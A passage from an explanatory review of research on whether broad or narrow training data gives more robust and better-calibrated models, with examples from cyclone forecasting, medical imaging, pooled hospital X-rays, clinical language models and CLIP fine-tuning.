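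These results are consistent with the cyclone experiment. Van Velthoven and colleagues defined a record as the most extreme value at one place in one calendar month. A temperature that is unprecedented in one town may be common in another, so the models may have learned from other places, as FourCastNet did from other oceans. Sun and colleagues removed strong cyclones from the training data worldwide, which left no other region to learn from.

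In *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026), researchers trained a rainfall model without the 96 most extreme storm periods, including Hurricane Harvey, and it still generated storms longer and more intense than any in its training data. However, they gave the model each storm's initial rainfall and set it to generate an extreme storm. FourCastNet had no such setting, so it had to predict that a storm would become extreme.

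Chalumeau and colleagues tested how well newer models forecast cyclones when their training data does include strong ones. For about 90% of the 41 storms they could compare in 2025, Google DeepMind's FGN predicted the storm's position more accurately than the leading physics-based system. GenCast, an earlier DeepMind model, did so for 78%. Both models still tended to underestimate the strongest winds.

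They also checked calibration. Each model made 49 forecasts per storm. If these are calibrated, the actual wind speed at a given place should be equally likely to fall below all 49, above all 49, or in any one of the gaps between them. For FGN and GenCast, it fell outside the range too often, except at long lead times, when most of the storms had faded. Their forecasts were too similar, which is a form of overconfidence. The physics-based system's forecasts were too spread out.

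Broader training data may not correct the models' weak cyclone winds. ERA5 covers the whole world over several decades, but it underestimates cyclones' peak winds throughout that record. FGN and GenCast were trained further on operational weather data with stronger winds, yet the intensities they predicted stayed closer to ERA5's than to the operational data's. Chalumeau and colleagues caution that this resemblance doesn't prove that ERA5 is the cause. If it is, training on more years of ERA5 would repeat the same error.

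### Similarity to the target

Broad data may help mainly because it is more likely to contain something close to the cases a model is used on. Lin and Heckel tested this idea on their MRI scans. For each test image, they used CLIP to find the most similar training image, then averaged these similarities over the test set. The more similar a training set was to the test set, the better the reconstructions. Combining several kinds of scan usually raised the similarity.

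Their best result on unseen data fits this explanation. On one of the four test datasets, a network trained on the 13 datasets performed almost as well as one trained on the target data. That test set consisted of brain images sliced from side to side, and the training data already included images from the same collection sliced in the other two directions. The result is still useful, but the test images differed from the training data much less than images from a new hospital would.

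What counts as similar depends on the task. Lin and Heckel also trained networks only on brain images without signs of disease, and found that they reconstructed diseased areas as accurately as networks also trained on diseased areas. Reconstruction relies on how scanner measurements relate to images, which is much the same for healthy and diseased tissue. But a network couldn't learn to diagnose the disease from images of healthy brains alone.

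The weather experiment shows that training data can resemble the test cases in one respect and still not help. Even without strong tropical cyclones, FourCastNet's training data contained plenty of pressures below 988 hPa, in storms outside the tropics, but these didn't help the model. In tropical cyclones, very low pressure goes with very strong wind, while in storms at higher latitudes the link is much looser. Sun and colleagues think this is why the model could learn from cyclones in another ocean but not from storms with equally low pressure closer to the poles.

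Similar subject matter seems to be less important in pretraining. Ramanujan and colleagues pretrained some networks only on ImageNet's animals and others only on its objects, with about 600,000 pictures each. After fine-tuning on the wildlife photographs, both groups had about the same effective robustness, though the animal group was slightly more accurate. Computer-generated fractal patterns were much less useful than photographs. Realistic artificial pictures did as well as photographs when 150,000 were used, but slightly worse with a million. Pretraining probably teaches a network general features of natural scenes, which appear in pictures of both furniture and deer, and fine-tuning then teaches it about the animals.

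A developer who knows where a model will be used should therefore look first for data from that place or one that works the same way. A few drives through a city are likely to help a self-driving car meant for a city more than many more drives on country roads. If the developer doesn't know where the model will be used, varied data is a reasonable substitute, because some of it is more likely to resemble the data the model is used on.

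## Whether broadly pretrained models are better calibrated

A broadly trained model can be more accurate than a narrow one on unfamiliar inputs and still be just as overconfident. Suppose that on scans from a new hospital, a narrow model is right 60% of the time with a mean confidence of 80%, and a pretrained model is right 75% of the time with a mean confidence of 95%. Both are overconfident by 20 points. Studies that measured calibration directly mostly found that pretrained models are better calibrated than models trained from scratch, but their results differ on how much the choice of pretraining data matters.

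### More pretraining images

In *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021), Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues measured the calibration of 180 image classifiers from 16 families on ImageNet and on shifted versions of it. Two recent designs, the vision transformer and MLP-Mixer, were among the most accurate and the best calibrated. Neither uses convolutions, the small filters that earlier image networks slide across a picture. Their calibration error rose more slowly than that of other families as the pictures became more distorted. Within most families, larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on ordinary pictures but better calibrated on strongly distorted ones.

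Both designs were pretrained on very large labelled datasets, which could have explained their calibration. To check, Minderer and colleagues compared versions of BiT, a family of convolutional networks, pretrained on 1.3 million, 12.8 million and 300 million images. They then fine-tuned every version on ImageNet. More pretraining images made the networks more accurate but had no consistent effect on calibration. After temperature scaling, a small BiT network had an ECE of 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185 with the three datasets, from smallest to largest, and a larger network had 0.0272, 0.0311 and 0.0236. They concluded that the amount of pretraining can't fully explain the differences in calibration between families, and suspected that architecture plays a large part.

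Longer pretraining made the networks more accurate but slightly worse calibrated, and the gain in accuracy usually outweighs the loss in calibration. Of two BiT networks, one had an error rate 8 points lower and the other had an ECE 0.009 lower. When a user could set aside low-confidence cases for a penalty, the more accurate network had the lower total penalty unless the user set aside more than about 70% of cases.

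The BiT comparison has two limits. It measured calibration on ImageNet, the same population the networks were fine-tuned on, so it would have missed any benefit that appears only on unfamiliar pictures. And the smallest pretraining set was ImageNet itself, which is already broad.

Naganuma, Hataya and colleagues (2023) did find a benefit on unfamiliar pictures in *An Empirical Study of Pre-trained Model Selection for Out-of-Distribution Generalization and Calibration*. They fine-tuned 100 pretrained networks on several kinds of picture and tested them on a kind they had left out. In one task, the networks learned from cartoons, photographs and sketches and then had to classify art. ECE on the left-out kind tended to fall as the networks got larger. It also fell when the same architecture was pretrained on a larger set, from 1.4 million images in 1,000 categories to as many as 14 million in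 about 22,000. Because the number of categories grew along with the number of images, we can't tell which of the two helped.

The team left networks pretrained on billions of web images out of its main comparison because those images may include some similar to the test images. One collection used to train CLIP models, for example, contains images similar to the sketches in a common test set. A network can appear to handle a new kind of image well when it was already trained on that kind. This is a real advantage of broad data for developers, but it is little evidence of how the network would handle a truly new kind of image.

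Naganuma and colleagues also warn against comparing the ECE of inaccurate models, because even a network that guesses at random can have a low ECE.

### Pretrained networks and networks trained from scratch

The comparisons above all used models with broad pretraining. Roschewitz and colleagues also tested models without it. For each of their eight tasks, they trained six architectures from random starting weights and fine-tuned four pretrained networks, or five if the task was medical. They did this with each of five training losses, for a total of 240 classifiers trained from scratch and 180 fine-tuned ones. The table lists five of the tasks.

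| Task | Training data | Shifted test data |
|---|---|---|
| Breast density in mammograms | One scanner model | Five other scanner models, and another image type from the first |
| Diabetic eye disease | One US collection | Collections from India and France |
| Tumours in tissue slides | Three hospitals | Two hospitals with different staining |
| Disease in chest X-rays | One collection | A collection with other scanners, patients and disease rates |
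| Animals in camera pictures | One set of wildlife cameras | Cameras in other places |

The fine-tuned classifiers were better calibrated than the from-scratch classifiers on both familiar and shifted data, whichever recalibration method the team applied. The baseline was strong, since the team had already recalibrated the from-scratch classifiers with one of the best methods in the study. The improvement was clearest in the Brier score, which partly reflects the fine-tuned classifiers' higher accuracy. But their ECE was also lower, so the benefit was not only in accuracy.

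Roschewitz and colleagues ruled out size as the reason the pretrained networks were better calibrated. They were larger than most of the other networks, but among the networks trained from scratch, calibration tended to get worse with size, so size alone should have made the pretrained networks worse calibrated. The team then compared two copies of the same vision transformer, one starting from random weights and the other from the weights of DINOv2, a network pretrained on a large and varied image collection. The copy that started from DINOv2 was better calibrated.

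This shows that pretraining helped, but not that its breadth was the reason. DINOv2 had learned from more images as well as more varied ones. A test of breadth alone would need a third copy of the model, pretrained on as many images as DINOv2 but from a single source. Quantity may not be the whole explanation, because the benefit was consistent across a set of tasks that included mammography. The from-scratch classifiers for that task had about 170,000 training images, all from one scanner model.

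### When confidence is too low

Some broadly pretrained models are underconfident, unlike the overconfident networks of 2017. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, compared three recent image classifiers (ConvNeXt, BEiT and EVA) with three older ones. On ordinary ImageNet pictures, the recent models were more accurate but worse calibrated, because they were underconfident. ConvNeXt had an accuracy of 86.2% and an ECE of 0.094, compared with 81.8% and 0.038 for an older vision transformer. If nearly all of ConvNeXt's calibration error was underconfidence, its mean confidence was about 77%.

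The calibration ranking reversed on images from a shifted distribution. On ImageNetV2, the recent models' ECE fell by 0.022 to 0.037, while the older models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because an older network misclassified them, the older models' calibration became much worse, while the recent models' calibration hardly changed.

A model's ECE can fall because two errors cancel, even if the model adjusts its confidence poorly. In this invented example, two models are equally accurate, and their confidence falls by the same amount when the pictures get harder. The only difference is that the cautious model starts out 9 points underconfident.

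| Pictures | Accuracy of both | Cautious model's confidence | Gap | Other model's confidence | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | 86% | 77% | −9 | 86% | 0 |
| Mild shift | 74% | 72% | −2 | 81% | +7 |
| Strong shift | 55% | 63% | +8 | 72% | +17 |

Under the mild shift, accuracy falls by 12 points and confidence by only 5. Both models' confidence should fall further, but the cautious model ends up close to calibrated because its confidence was too low to begin with. A stronger shift makes it overconfident as well. Its good result therefore depends on the size of the shift, which a developer usually can't know in advance. Correcting its underconfidence on familiar pictures would make it overconfident under the mild shift, like the other model. Hekler and colleagues saw something similar when recalibrating EVA on ordinary pictures raised its ECE on ImageNetV2.

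But cancelling errors don't explain the whole improvement. As the pictures got harder, confidence rose relative to accuracy in all the models, but much less in the recent ones. ConvNeXt remained underconfident even under severe shifts. After recalibration on ordinary pictures, which removes most of the initial advantage, the recent models still had a lower ECE than the older ones on shifted pictures.

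It is harder to say how much of this is due to broad pretraining. All three recent models were pretrained on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, while two of the older ones were trained only on the usual 1,000. But the older vision transformer was also pretrained broadly, on about 21,000 categories, and its calibration still got worse under shift. The recent models also differ in design and regularisation, and the study didn't separate these causes.

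### The same designs on medical images

Hekler and colleagues then fine-tuned four of the designs on medical images, and the ranking changed. The datasets were 780 breast ultrasound images, about 5,600 chest X-rays of children, about 10,000 pictures of skin lesions and about 109,000 retinal scans. On all four datasets, the two convolutional designs (ConvNeXt and the older ResNet) were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers (BEiT and the older vision transformer). On ImageNet, the older vision transformer had been better calibrated than ConvNeXt, and Minderer and colleagues had found designs without convolutions among the best calibrated. A developer who used ImageNet calibration to choose a design for a medical task could easily have chosen the wrong one.

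The recent models' unusual behaviour under shift also disappeared. When the team distorted the skin pictures, ECE rose along with the error rate in all four models, although ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE and the highest accuracy. The same designs had lost their robustness on a different kind of picture, which the team takes as evidence that the robustness on ImageNet came from training, particularly pretraining on vast numbers of similar pictures. Another possibility is that fine-tuning on the skin pictures removed the models' initial underconfidence, leaving nothing to offset the growing overconfidence.

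These results don't conflict with the benefit that Roschewitz and colleagues found on medical tasks, because all of Hekler and colleagues' medical models started from ImageNet weights. Their study compares model designs and includes no models trained from scratch.

### Forecasting unfamiliar series

Forecasting allows a more direct comparison of broad and narrow training. Adler and colleagues tested five time series foundation models, which learn from many series in different fields and can then forecast a new one without further training. They compared these with two models fitted to the training part of each dataset: ARIMA, a classical statistical model that forecasts from a series' own past, and N-BEATS, a neural network. The six datasets covered hourly reviews, daily shop sales, blood glucose, heart rate, daily crime and monthly patents.

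The models forecast quantiles. A 90% quantile is a value that the outcome should stay at or below 90% of the time. The team measured miscalibration with the probabilistic calibration error (PCE):

PCE = (1/9) Σ_q |q − share of outcomes at or below the predicted q-quantile|,

where q takes the nine values 0.1, 0.2, and so on up to 0.9. If only 80% of outcomes fall at or below a model's 90% quantiles, that level has an error of 0.1. A PCE of 0 is perfect, and the worst possible value, 0.5, occurs when every outcome falls on the same side of all nine quantiles. Like the ECE, the measure ignores sharpness.

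The broadly trained models generally had a PCE close to or below 0.05 and were better calibrated than ARIMA and N-BEATS. The broad models were not consistently overconfident or underconfident, while the two fitted models were usually underconfident, with ranges that were too wide. On the patents dataset, however, all seven models had high calibration errors and were overconfident.

This is a strong result for broad training, because the fitted models had the advantage of learning from the same series they were tested on. On the shop sales, two of the five broad models had this advantage too, since their training data included that dataset. But the models differed in more than their data. The broad ones were trained with a loss that directly rewards accurate quantiles, which Adler and colleagues think is probably why they avoid the overconfidence common in image and text models. The form of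 the forecast also matters. When the team trained new output layers on the broad models' internal features, layers that forecast a normal distribution were consistently underconfident, and more flexible ones did better. Narrow data also can't be the only reason for ARIMA's poor calibration. On artificial series that ARIMA could in principle forecast perfectly, its point forecasts were good, but its probabilities were still less well calibrated than the broad models'.

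The advantage may also not extend to distant forecasts. Some of the broad models forecast a long period in pieces, using each piece as input for the next. All the models that did this became overconfident, and shorter pieces made the problem worse. The study didn't test series whose behaviour changes, so it can't show whether the broad models would stay calibrated after such a change.

### Satellite images under cloud

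Broad pretraining did not prevent severe overconfidence in a study of satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy: Assessing Calibration of Geospatial Foundation Models and Their Sensitivity to Distribution Shifts*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) compared eight networks pretrained on satellite or aerial images with seven pretrained on everyday images, a group the study labels ImageNet. They also tested a model with random filters and no pretraining. They left each network unchanged and trained only a linear classifier on its output, using four datasets of labelled scenes. They then added artificial cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, each at five levels. The table gives the average ECE on clean images and at the middle level.

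| Test images | Satellite pretraining | ImageNet pretraining | Random filters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.034 | 0.038 | 0.039 |
| Cloud | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.65 |
| Sensor noise | 0.69 | 0.43 | 0.92 |
| Motion blur | 0.17 | 0.07 | 0.17 |

The two pretrained groups were also about equally accurate on clean images, at 85% and 84%, so the clean results did not predict how the groups would differ on distorted images. With cloud distortion, average accuracy across all 16 models fell to 34% at the middle level and 15% at the highest, and almost every model became overconfident. The satellite group had a higher expected calibration error (ECE) than the ImageNet group for every distortion at every level, although it lost only slightly more accuracy.

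This fits the finding that pretraining is better than none, at least for cloud and noise, where both pretrained groups had a much lower ECE than the random filters. But it counts against the idea that pretraining data should resemble the target. The satellite networks were pretrained on images much closer to the test images, often from many regions and sensors, yet their confidence was less reliable than that of networks pretrained on everyday pictures.

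Lehmann and colleagues suggest a reason. When they distorted an image, the satellite networks' internal representations changed less than the ImageNet networks' did. On a similarity scale where 1 means the arrangement of the images hasn't changed, the satellite group averaged about 0.82 and the ImageNet group about 0.61. These representations are the linear classifier's only input, so if they barely change, its confidence barely changes either, even when the image has lost the details needed for a correct answer. The evidence is only a correlation, and Panopticon, a satellite network built to work with any sensor, is a clear exception. Its representations were also stable, but it made the fewest confident errors of this kind.

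The two groups also differed in architecture, size and training method, so the pretraining images may not be the cause. The training method is especially relevant because developers of networks for everyday pictures often blur the training images and alter their colours, which exposes the networks to damaged inputs. Satellite networks more often learn from images that developers have only cropped, flipped or partly masked. If this explains the overconfidence, the satellite data covered many places but too few viewing conditions, and degraded training images might help more than images of additional regions. The study doesn't test this explanation or whether fine-tuning the whole network would reduce the overconfidence.

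## When narrow data gives the more reliable model

Most of the comparisons so far favour broad training data. But adding sources can make a model worse, and a model trained on data from the place where people will use it can outperform one trained on much broader data.

### Mixing sources of images

Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, trained CLIP models on captioned images from six sources: Flickr, Reddit, Wikipedia, the stock-photo site Shutterstock and two collections from the wider web. They measured the models' effective robustness on four shifted versions of ImageNet. No source was best on all four. For example, Shutterstock gave the best results on sketches, and Reddit gave the best results on objects with unusual backgrounds and viewpoints.

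Mixing sources did not combine these strengths. Models trained on 7.5 million images from Flickr and 7.5 million from LAION, one of the web collections, were more robust than models trained on 15 million images from the worse source, but less robust than models trained on 15 million from the better one. The same was true of models trained on all 30 million images. As the proportions of the mixture changed, robustness moved smoothly from one source's level to the other's.

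Their explanation uses a simple two-class problem. Each input is yθ plus random noise, where the label y is 1 or −1 and θ is a direction that depends on the source. A basic training method multiplies each input by its label and averages the results, so the noise mostly cancels and θ remains. With n₁ examples from one source and n₂ from another, it learns

(n₁θ₁ + n₂θ₂) / (n₁ + n₂).

The classifier has to use this one compromise direction for every input. It does better on test sets whose own direction is closer to this one.

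Suppose the best direction for ordinary photographs is 0 degrees and the best for sketches is 60 degrees. Source A teaches a direction of 0 degrees, source B teaches 30, and an equal mixture teaches 15. If the two test sets are equally noisy, the theory gives these figures for classifiers that get 84% of ordinary photographs right:

| Training data | Accuracy on sketches |
|---|---|
| Source A | 69% |
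| Equal mixture | 77% |
| Source B | 84% |

A neural network could learn a different rule for each kind of input, as the MRI networks did when they learned several kinds of scan without losing performance. The CLIP models behaved more like the simple classifier. Averaging the outputs of two models, each trained on one source, gave about the same robustness as training one model on both sources combined.

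The study measured accuracy, not confidence, so it doesn't tell us whether mixing sources affects calibration.

### Shortcuts created by pooling

Pooling data from two hospitals can create a shortcut that neither hospital's data contains. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images, but in only 1.2% of those from NIH and 1.0% of those from Indiana. The team trained networks on NIH images, Mount Sinai images or both, and got these AUROCs:

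| Training data | NIH test | Mount Sinai test | NIH and Mount Sinai together | Indiana test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

Within each hospital, the joint network ranked patients no better than that hospital's own network. Its large apparent improvement, to 0.931 on the combined test, came from ranking Mount Sinai patients above NIH patients. A rule that ignored the image and used only each hospital's pneumonia rate scored 0.861. A network trained to recognise the hospital from the image was right for more than 99.9% of the images from these two. One clue was a metal marker that technicians place beside the patient, but most other parts of the image also indicated the hospital.

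The joint network also had the highest AUROC in Indiana, so these results don't show that pooling did harm there. They don't show a clear benefit either, because only 39 of the Indiana images showed pneumonia. The evidence of harm comes from a controlled experiment. Zech and colleagues built training sets from 10,000 patients at each of the two hospitals, always with 5% pneumonia overall, and changed only how the cases were split between the hospitals. When both hospitals had the same rate, the network scored 0.739 on the combined test and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on the combined test but only 0.641 in Indiana.

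A model trained on images from one hospital can still be badly calibrated at another. The calibration slope, which is ideally 1, was 0.047 for the Mount Sinai network on NIH images and 10.4 for the NIH network on Mount Sinai images. The Mount Sinai network's predictions were far too spread out and the NIH network's were far too close together, probably in large part because the pneumonia rates were so different. Training on one hospital's images also doesn't rule out shortcuts. Mount Sinai used different makes of scanner in its wards and its emergency department, and a network could tell which of the two an image came from perfectly. Pneumonia was more common among the ward patients, so a network could use where an image was taken to help predict the diagnosis.

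In *When More is Less*, Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested how often pooling data makes a model worse. They used four public collections of chest X-rays and nine diagnostic labels, and compared networks trained on one collection with networks trained on that collection plus a second. The test images came from both collections. For each network, they measured accuracy separately for people with and without the disease at each hospital, and recorded the lowest of the four accuracies.

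Adding the second hospital lowered this worst-group accuracy in 47 of 108 comparisons (43%), even though the test included patients from the added hospital. When the total number of images stayed the same, it fell in 51%. In 37 of the 47 cases, accuracy rose for the patients whom a hospital shortcut would classify correctly and fell for the others, which is good evidence that the networks were using the shortcut. A second hospital nearly always helped networks detect an enlarged heart, but often made them worse at detecting pneumonia, which is harder to see.

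One remedy is to discard images until both hospitals have the same rate of disease. In the 47 cases where pooling had hurt, this improved the pooled network in 45, but the improved network beat the single-hospital network in only 33. Using a fixed cut-off may also have caused part of the original harm. Adding a hospital with little disease tends to lower a network's probabilities, so more sick patients fall below the cut-off. A lower cut-off could identify some of them.

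### Choosing which hospitals to add

Pooling data can also hurt when there is no obvious shortcut, because the added patients are too different. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024), in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 US hospitals, with 1,500 training patients from each. For one hospital, a logistic regression trained on its own patients had an AUROC of 0.842. Adding patients from the three most similar hospitals, for a total of 6,000, raised this to 0.855, but adding the same number from the three least similar hospitals lowered it to 0.826. Adding a mixture from all the other hospitals left it unchanged.

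The team measured similarity by training a classifier to tell two hospitals' patients apart, much as Ben-David and colleagues suggest for estimating divergence. The score was only a rough guide to how AUROC changed when a model moved between hospitals (correlation −0.30), though differences in age, sex and race did not help predict it. The differences in AUROC are also small for a test set of 400 patients, of whom perhaps 20 to 40 died. With a neural network instead of logistic regression, even data from the three least similar hospitals helped slightly in one case.

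Local data wasn't always best. At one hospital where only 1.9% of patients died, a model trained on another hospital's patients had an AUROC 0.06 higher than one trained on the hospital's own. The local model's 1,500 training patients would have included about 28 deaths, which is very few to learn from.

### A language model for one health system

The strongest recent case for specialised data comes from NYU Langone Health, a group of hospitals in New York. *Generalist Foundation Models Are Not Clinical Enough for Hospital Operations* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes a family of language models called Lang1. The researchers pretrained the models on 80 billion tokens (short pieces of text) from the group's medical records and 627 billion from the internet, sampling equally from the two. They then fine-tuned them to predict readmission within 30 days, death in hospital, length of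 stay, refusal of an insurance claim, and a score for chronic illness.

On records from 2024, the version with a billion parameters had an AUROC 0.036 to 0.068 higher than general models fine-tuned on the same tasks, including one 70 times its size. It also beat the best result from any model without fine-tuning, by margins ranging from 0.017 for deaths to 0.237 for insurance refusals. The largest of those models had 671 billion parameters.

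The larger gap isn't a fair measure of what clinical pretraining adds, because the general models had no labelled examples from the hospitals. Lang1 was also close to chance without such examples, with an AUROC for readmission of 0.48 before fine-tuning and 0.77 afterwards. Llama 3.2 1B, a general model of similar size, went from 0.56 to 0.72. The comparison with the largest fine-tuned model is also slightly uneven, because the team could adjust only a small set of added weights in that model but all the weights in Lang1.

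Lang1 was trained on both narrow and broad data. Jiang and colleagues compared versions pretrained on different data and found that adding internet text didn't significantly reduce performance on the hospital tasks. Lang1's advantage came from including a large amount of data that matched those tasks, rather than from excluding other data.

### When general models win

In *ClinicRealm*, Zhu, Gao and colleagues (2024) found the opposite for similar tasks. They used clinical notes from a public dataset to compare general models, without fine-tuning, with smaller language models they had fine-tuned on the notes.

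| Task | Best general model | Best fine-tuned clinical model |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.976 | 0.915 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.876 | 0.760 |

These are AUROCs, with standard errors of several points for the clinical model, GatorTron. GatorTron dates from 2022 and has 345 million parameters, while DeepSeek-R1, the best general model for predicting deaths, has 671 billion. The result shows that a modern general model can beat an old specialised one, but it doesn't show that specialised data is no longer useful. *Do We Still Need Clinical Language Models?* (2023) found that clinical models of GatorTron's size substantially outperformed general models of the time that were given only prompts.

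When the records were tables of measurements instead of notes, conventional models trained on plenty of patients did best. With only ten training patients, the general language models beat most of the conventional ones.

Tests on medical questions also give mixed results, partly because they make different comparisons. *Medmarks* (2026) compared medical models with the general models they were built from, and found that medical training helped on most of its datasets. In one comparison on open-ended tasks, the medical model Baichuan M3 scored 0.568, compared with 0.516 for the general model Qwen3. *LiveMedBench* (2026) compared models of all sizes, and general models consistently did better than medical ones. The general model GPT-5.2 led with 39.2%. MedGemma, a medical model with 27 billion parameters, scored 5.9%, close to the 6.4% of the general model Gemini 2.5 Flash.

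Both findings can be true if medical training improves a model of a given size, but not enough to match a much larger and better general one. The results of *BRIDGE* (2025) fit this explanation. In its test of models on clinical text, MedGemma was the best medical model but ranked 14th of 95 overall, ahead of several larger general models. *HIVMedQA* (2025) found that most medical models were no better than general ones at answering questions about HIV care, and suggests that fine-tuning on a narrow set of medical texts had made them somewhat less flexible with language.

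The choice of questions can also favour one kind of system. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), US physicians who didn't know which system had written each answer rated OpenEvidence, a specialised clinical tool, above GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from OpenEvidence users. General tools did better in an earlier study, which used questions from an organisation's ChatGPT users. Each kind of system did better on questions from its own users, as one would expect if it matters that training or design matches the use. But the physicians' ratings are weak evidence about the effect of training data, because the paper attributes OpenEvidence's lead to engineering and customisation.

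None of these figures shows whether specialised or general models are better calibrated. Zhu and colleagues measured ranking, and the question tests scored the answers. Jiang and colleagues plotted Lang1's calibration and found it good after fine-tuning, but they gave no such plots for the general models. Lang1's good calibration may come more from fine-tuning on hundreds of thousands of labelled records from the same hospitals than from its pretraining. Stanford HAI's *why zero shot clinical predictions are risky* cautions that models that generate future health records still lack the rigorous calibration needed for clinical use, so training on medical records does not guarantee good calibration.

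### When to choose narrow data

The case for narrow data is strongest when a model will be used only where its data came from. Epic designed its second sepsis model for this, so each hospital can fit it to its own patients. Local data has to be plentiful, though, especially if the model has had little training on the subject. Jiang and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Lang1 and Llama on records from either New York or a Boston hospital, then evaluating them on Boston patients.

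| Task in Boston | Model | Fine-tuned on New York records | Fine-tuned on Boston records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | Lang1 | 0.664 | 0.677 |
| Readmission | Llama | 0.608 | 0.583 |
| Death in hospital | Lang1 | 0.837 | 0.855 |
| Death in hospital | Llama | 0.831 | 0.773 |

Lang1 did slightly better with the local Boston records, although the differences are within the margin of error. Llama did better with the New York records, which were far more numerous (362,259 examples for readmission, compared with 42,180 from Boston). When the team cut the New York set to the size of the Boston one, Llama did about equally well with either. A developer with a general model and a few thousand local records may therefore do better with a larger set from somewhere else.

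The training data also has to keep matching the setting where the model is used. Lang1 predicted readmissions less well in 2024 than in the earlier years covered by its fine-tuning data, even at the same hospitals. Narrow data is safer if the developers can keep testing the model and retrain it when its performance drops. Jiang and colleagues estimate that pretraining the billion-parameter version cost about $180,000, which a large hospital group could afford but a small clinic could not.

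The case for keeping sources separate is strongest when the same input predicts different outcomes in different places. Suppose hospital A uses portable X-ray machines for patients too ill to leave their beds, while hospital B uses them for routine checks and sends people with symptoms to the X-ray department. Each hospital has 1,000 patients, half of them X-rayed on a portable machine. At A, 80% of the portable group and 20% of the others have pneumonia. At B, the figures are reversed.

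A model whose only input is the type of machine would learn the right rule for either hospital if it were trained on that hospital's data alone. In the pooled data, 500 of the 1,000 patients in each group have pneumonia, so a model trained on both hospitals predicts a 50% chance of pneumonia for every patient.

| Model | Tested at | Confidence | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | A | 80% | 80% | 0.16 |
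| Trained on A | B | 80% | 20% | 0.52 |
| Trained on both | A or B | 50% | 50% | 0.25 |

The model trained on pooled data from both hospitals is perfectly calibrated at each, but its predictions are useless. The model trained only on hospital A's data is accurate and calibrated at A. At hospital B it is just as confident, but its predictions are worse than guessing.

An unequal pool causes a different problem. With 3,000 patients from A and 1,000 from B, 65% of the portable group have pneumonia, compared with 35% of the others. The pooled model then follows A's rule with 65% confidence. It is right 80% of the time at A, where it is underconfident, and 20% of the time at B, where it is badly overconfident. If a developer tested it on the pooled patients, it would be 65% accurate and look perfectly calibrated.

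Including each patient's hospital as an input can solve this, but only if the model can use the type of machine differently at each hospital. A logistic regression that only adds a fixed amount to the score for one hospital would still give everyone 50% in the equal pool. A more flexible model could learn both rules and reach 80% accuracy at each hospital. Finding out which rule applies at a third hospital would still require some labelled patients from there.

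## What fine-tuning on a narrow dataset does to a broad model's confidence

Lang1 was well calibrated after fine-tuning, but many pretrained models lose some calibration. The effect depends on how long the fine-tuning lasts, what the model learns from the examples, and whether later inputs resemble those examples.

### Rising confidence in small language models

In *A Close Look into the Calibration of Pre-trained Language Models*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2022) fine-tuned T5 and RoBERTa, which are small language models by today's standards, on tasks such as sorting news by topic. They varied six factors, including the number of examples, the length of training and the number of adjustable weights, and saw the same two stages each time. Early on, accuracy and confidence both rose, but at different speeds, so the ECE went up and down. Later, accuracy levelled off while confidence kept rising,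 so the ECE rose. Soudry and colleagues had described similar growth in linear classifiers, whose scores keep getting larger even after the classifiers get every training example right.

Confidence in wrong answers rose throughout training and was higher in pretrained models than in models without pretraining. Chen and colleagues took this as a sign that the models mostly don't learn what they don't know. But this measure is harder to interpret than the ECE, because even a calibrated model can be confident in its wrong answers. For example, a calibrated model that gives every answer a confidence of 0.95 is still wrong 5% of the time. The late rise in ECE is better evidence of a problem.

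They also fine-tuned T5 on MNLI and tested it on two unfamiliar sets of sentence pairs, HANS and ANLI. People wrote the ANLI pairs to fool language models.

| Test set | Accuracy | Mean confidence | Confidence when right | Confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 86.5% | 94.9% | 96.5% | 84.1% |
| HANS | 55.1% | 92.4% | 94.0% | 90.3% |
| ANLI | 31.3% | 85.6% | 83.8% | 86.4% |

The model's accuracy fell by 55 points from MNLI to ANLI, while its confidence fell by 9. On ANLI it was slightly more confident when it was wrong than when it was right, so sending its low-confidence answers to a human checker would have caught no more errors than sending answers chosen at random.

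HANS and ANLI are both harder and less familiar than MNLI, so these results mix the effects of difficulty and unfamiliarity. Difficulty clearly matters, since Chen and colleagues found that the models were better calibrated on the unfamiliar data when the fine-tuning task was the harder one.

### Familiar and new classes in CLIP

A cleaner test takes all the pictures from the same source and varies only whether the model was tuned on their classes. In *Open-Vocabulary Calibration for Fine-tuned CLIP*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2024) split the classes in each of 11 image datasets into two groups, tuned CLIP on a few pictures from one group, and tested it on both. With a set of flower pictures, for example, they tuned CLIP on some species and left out others.

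CLIP turns a picture and a phrase such as "a photo of a tulip" into two vectors. The logit for "tulip" is 100 times the cosine of the angle between them. Prompt tuning replaces the words "a photo of a" with a few vectors fitted to the labelled pictures, and leaves CLIP's own weights unchanged. CLIP then uses the same fitted vectors for every class name, including names that weren't in the tuning data.

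CLIP was well calibrated before tuning. Wang and colleagues compared seven tuning methods and found that the tuned models tended to be underconfident on the classes they were tuned on and overconfident on new ones.

After tuning, the text vectors of the new classes lay apart from those of the tuned classes. The further away a new class was, the more confident the model tended to be when it chose that class, and the larger its calibration error. Kang, Setlur and colleagues found the opposite with unfamiliar pictures, where predictions drifted towards a cautious guess. Here, the unfamiliar part is the combination of a new class name and a prompt fitted to other names.

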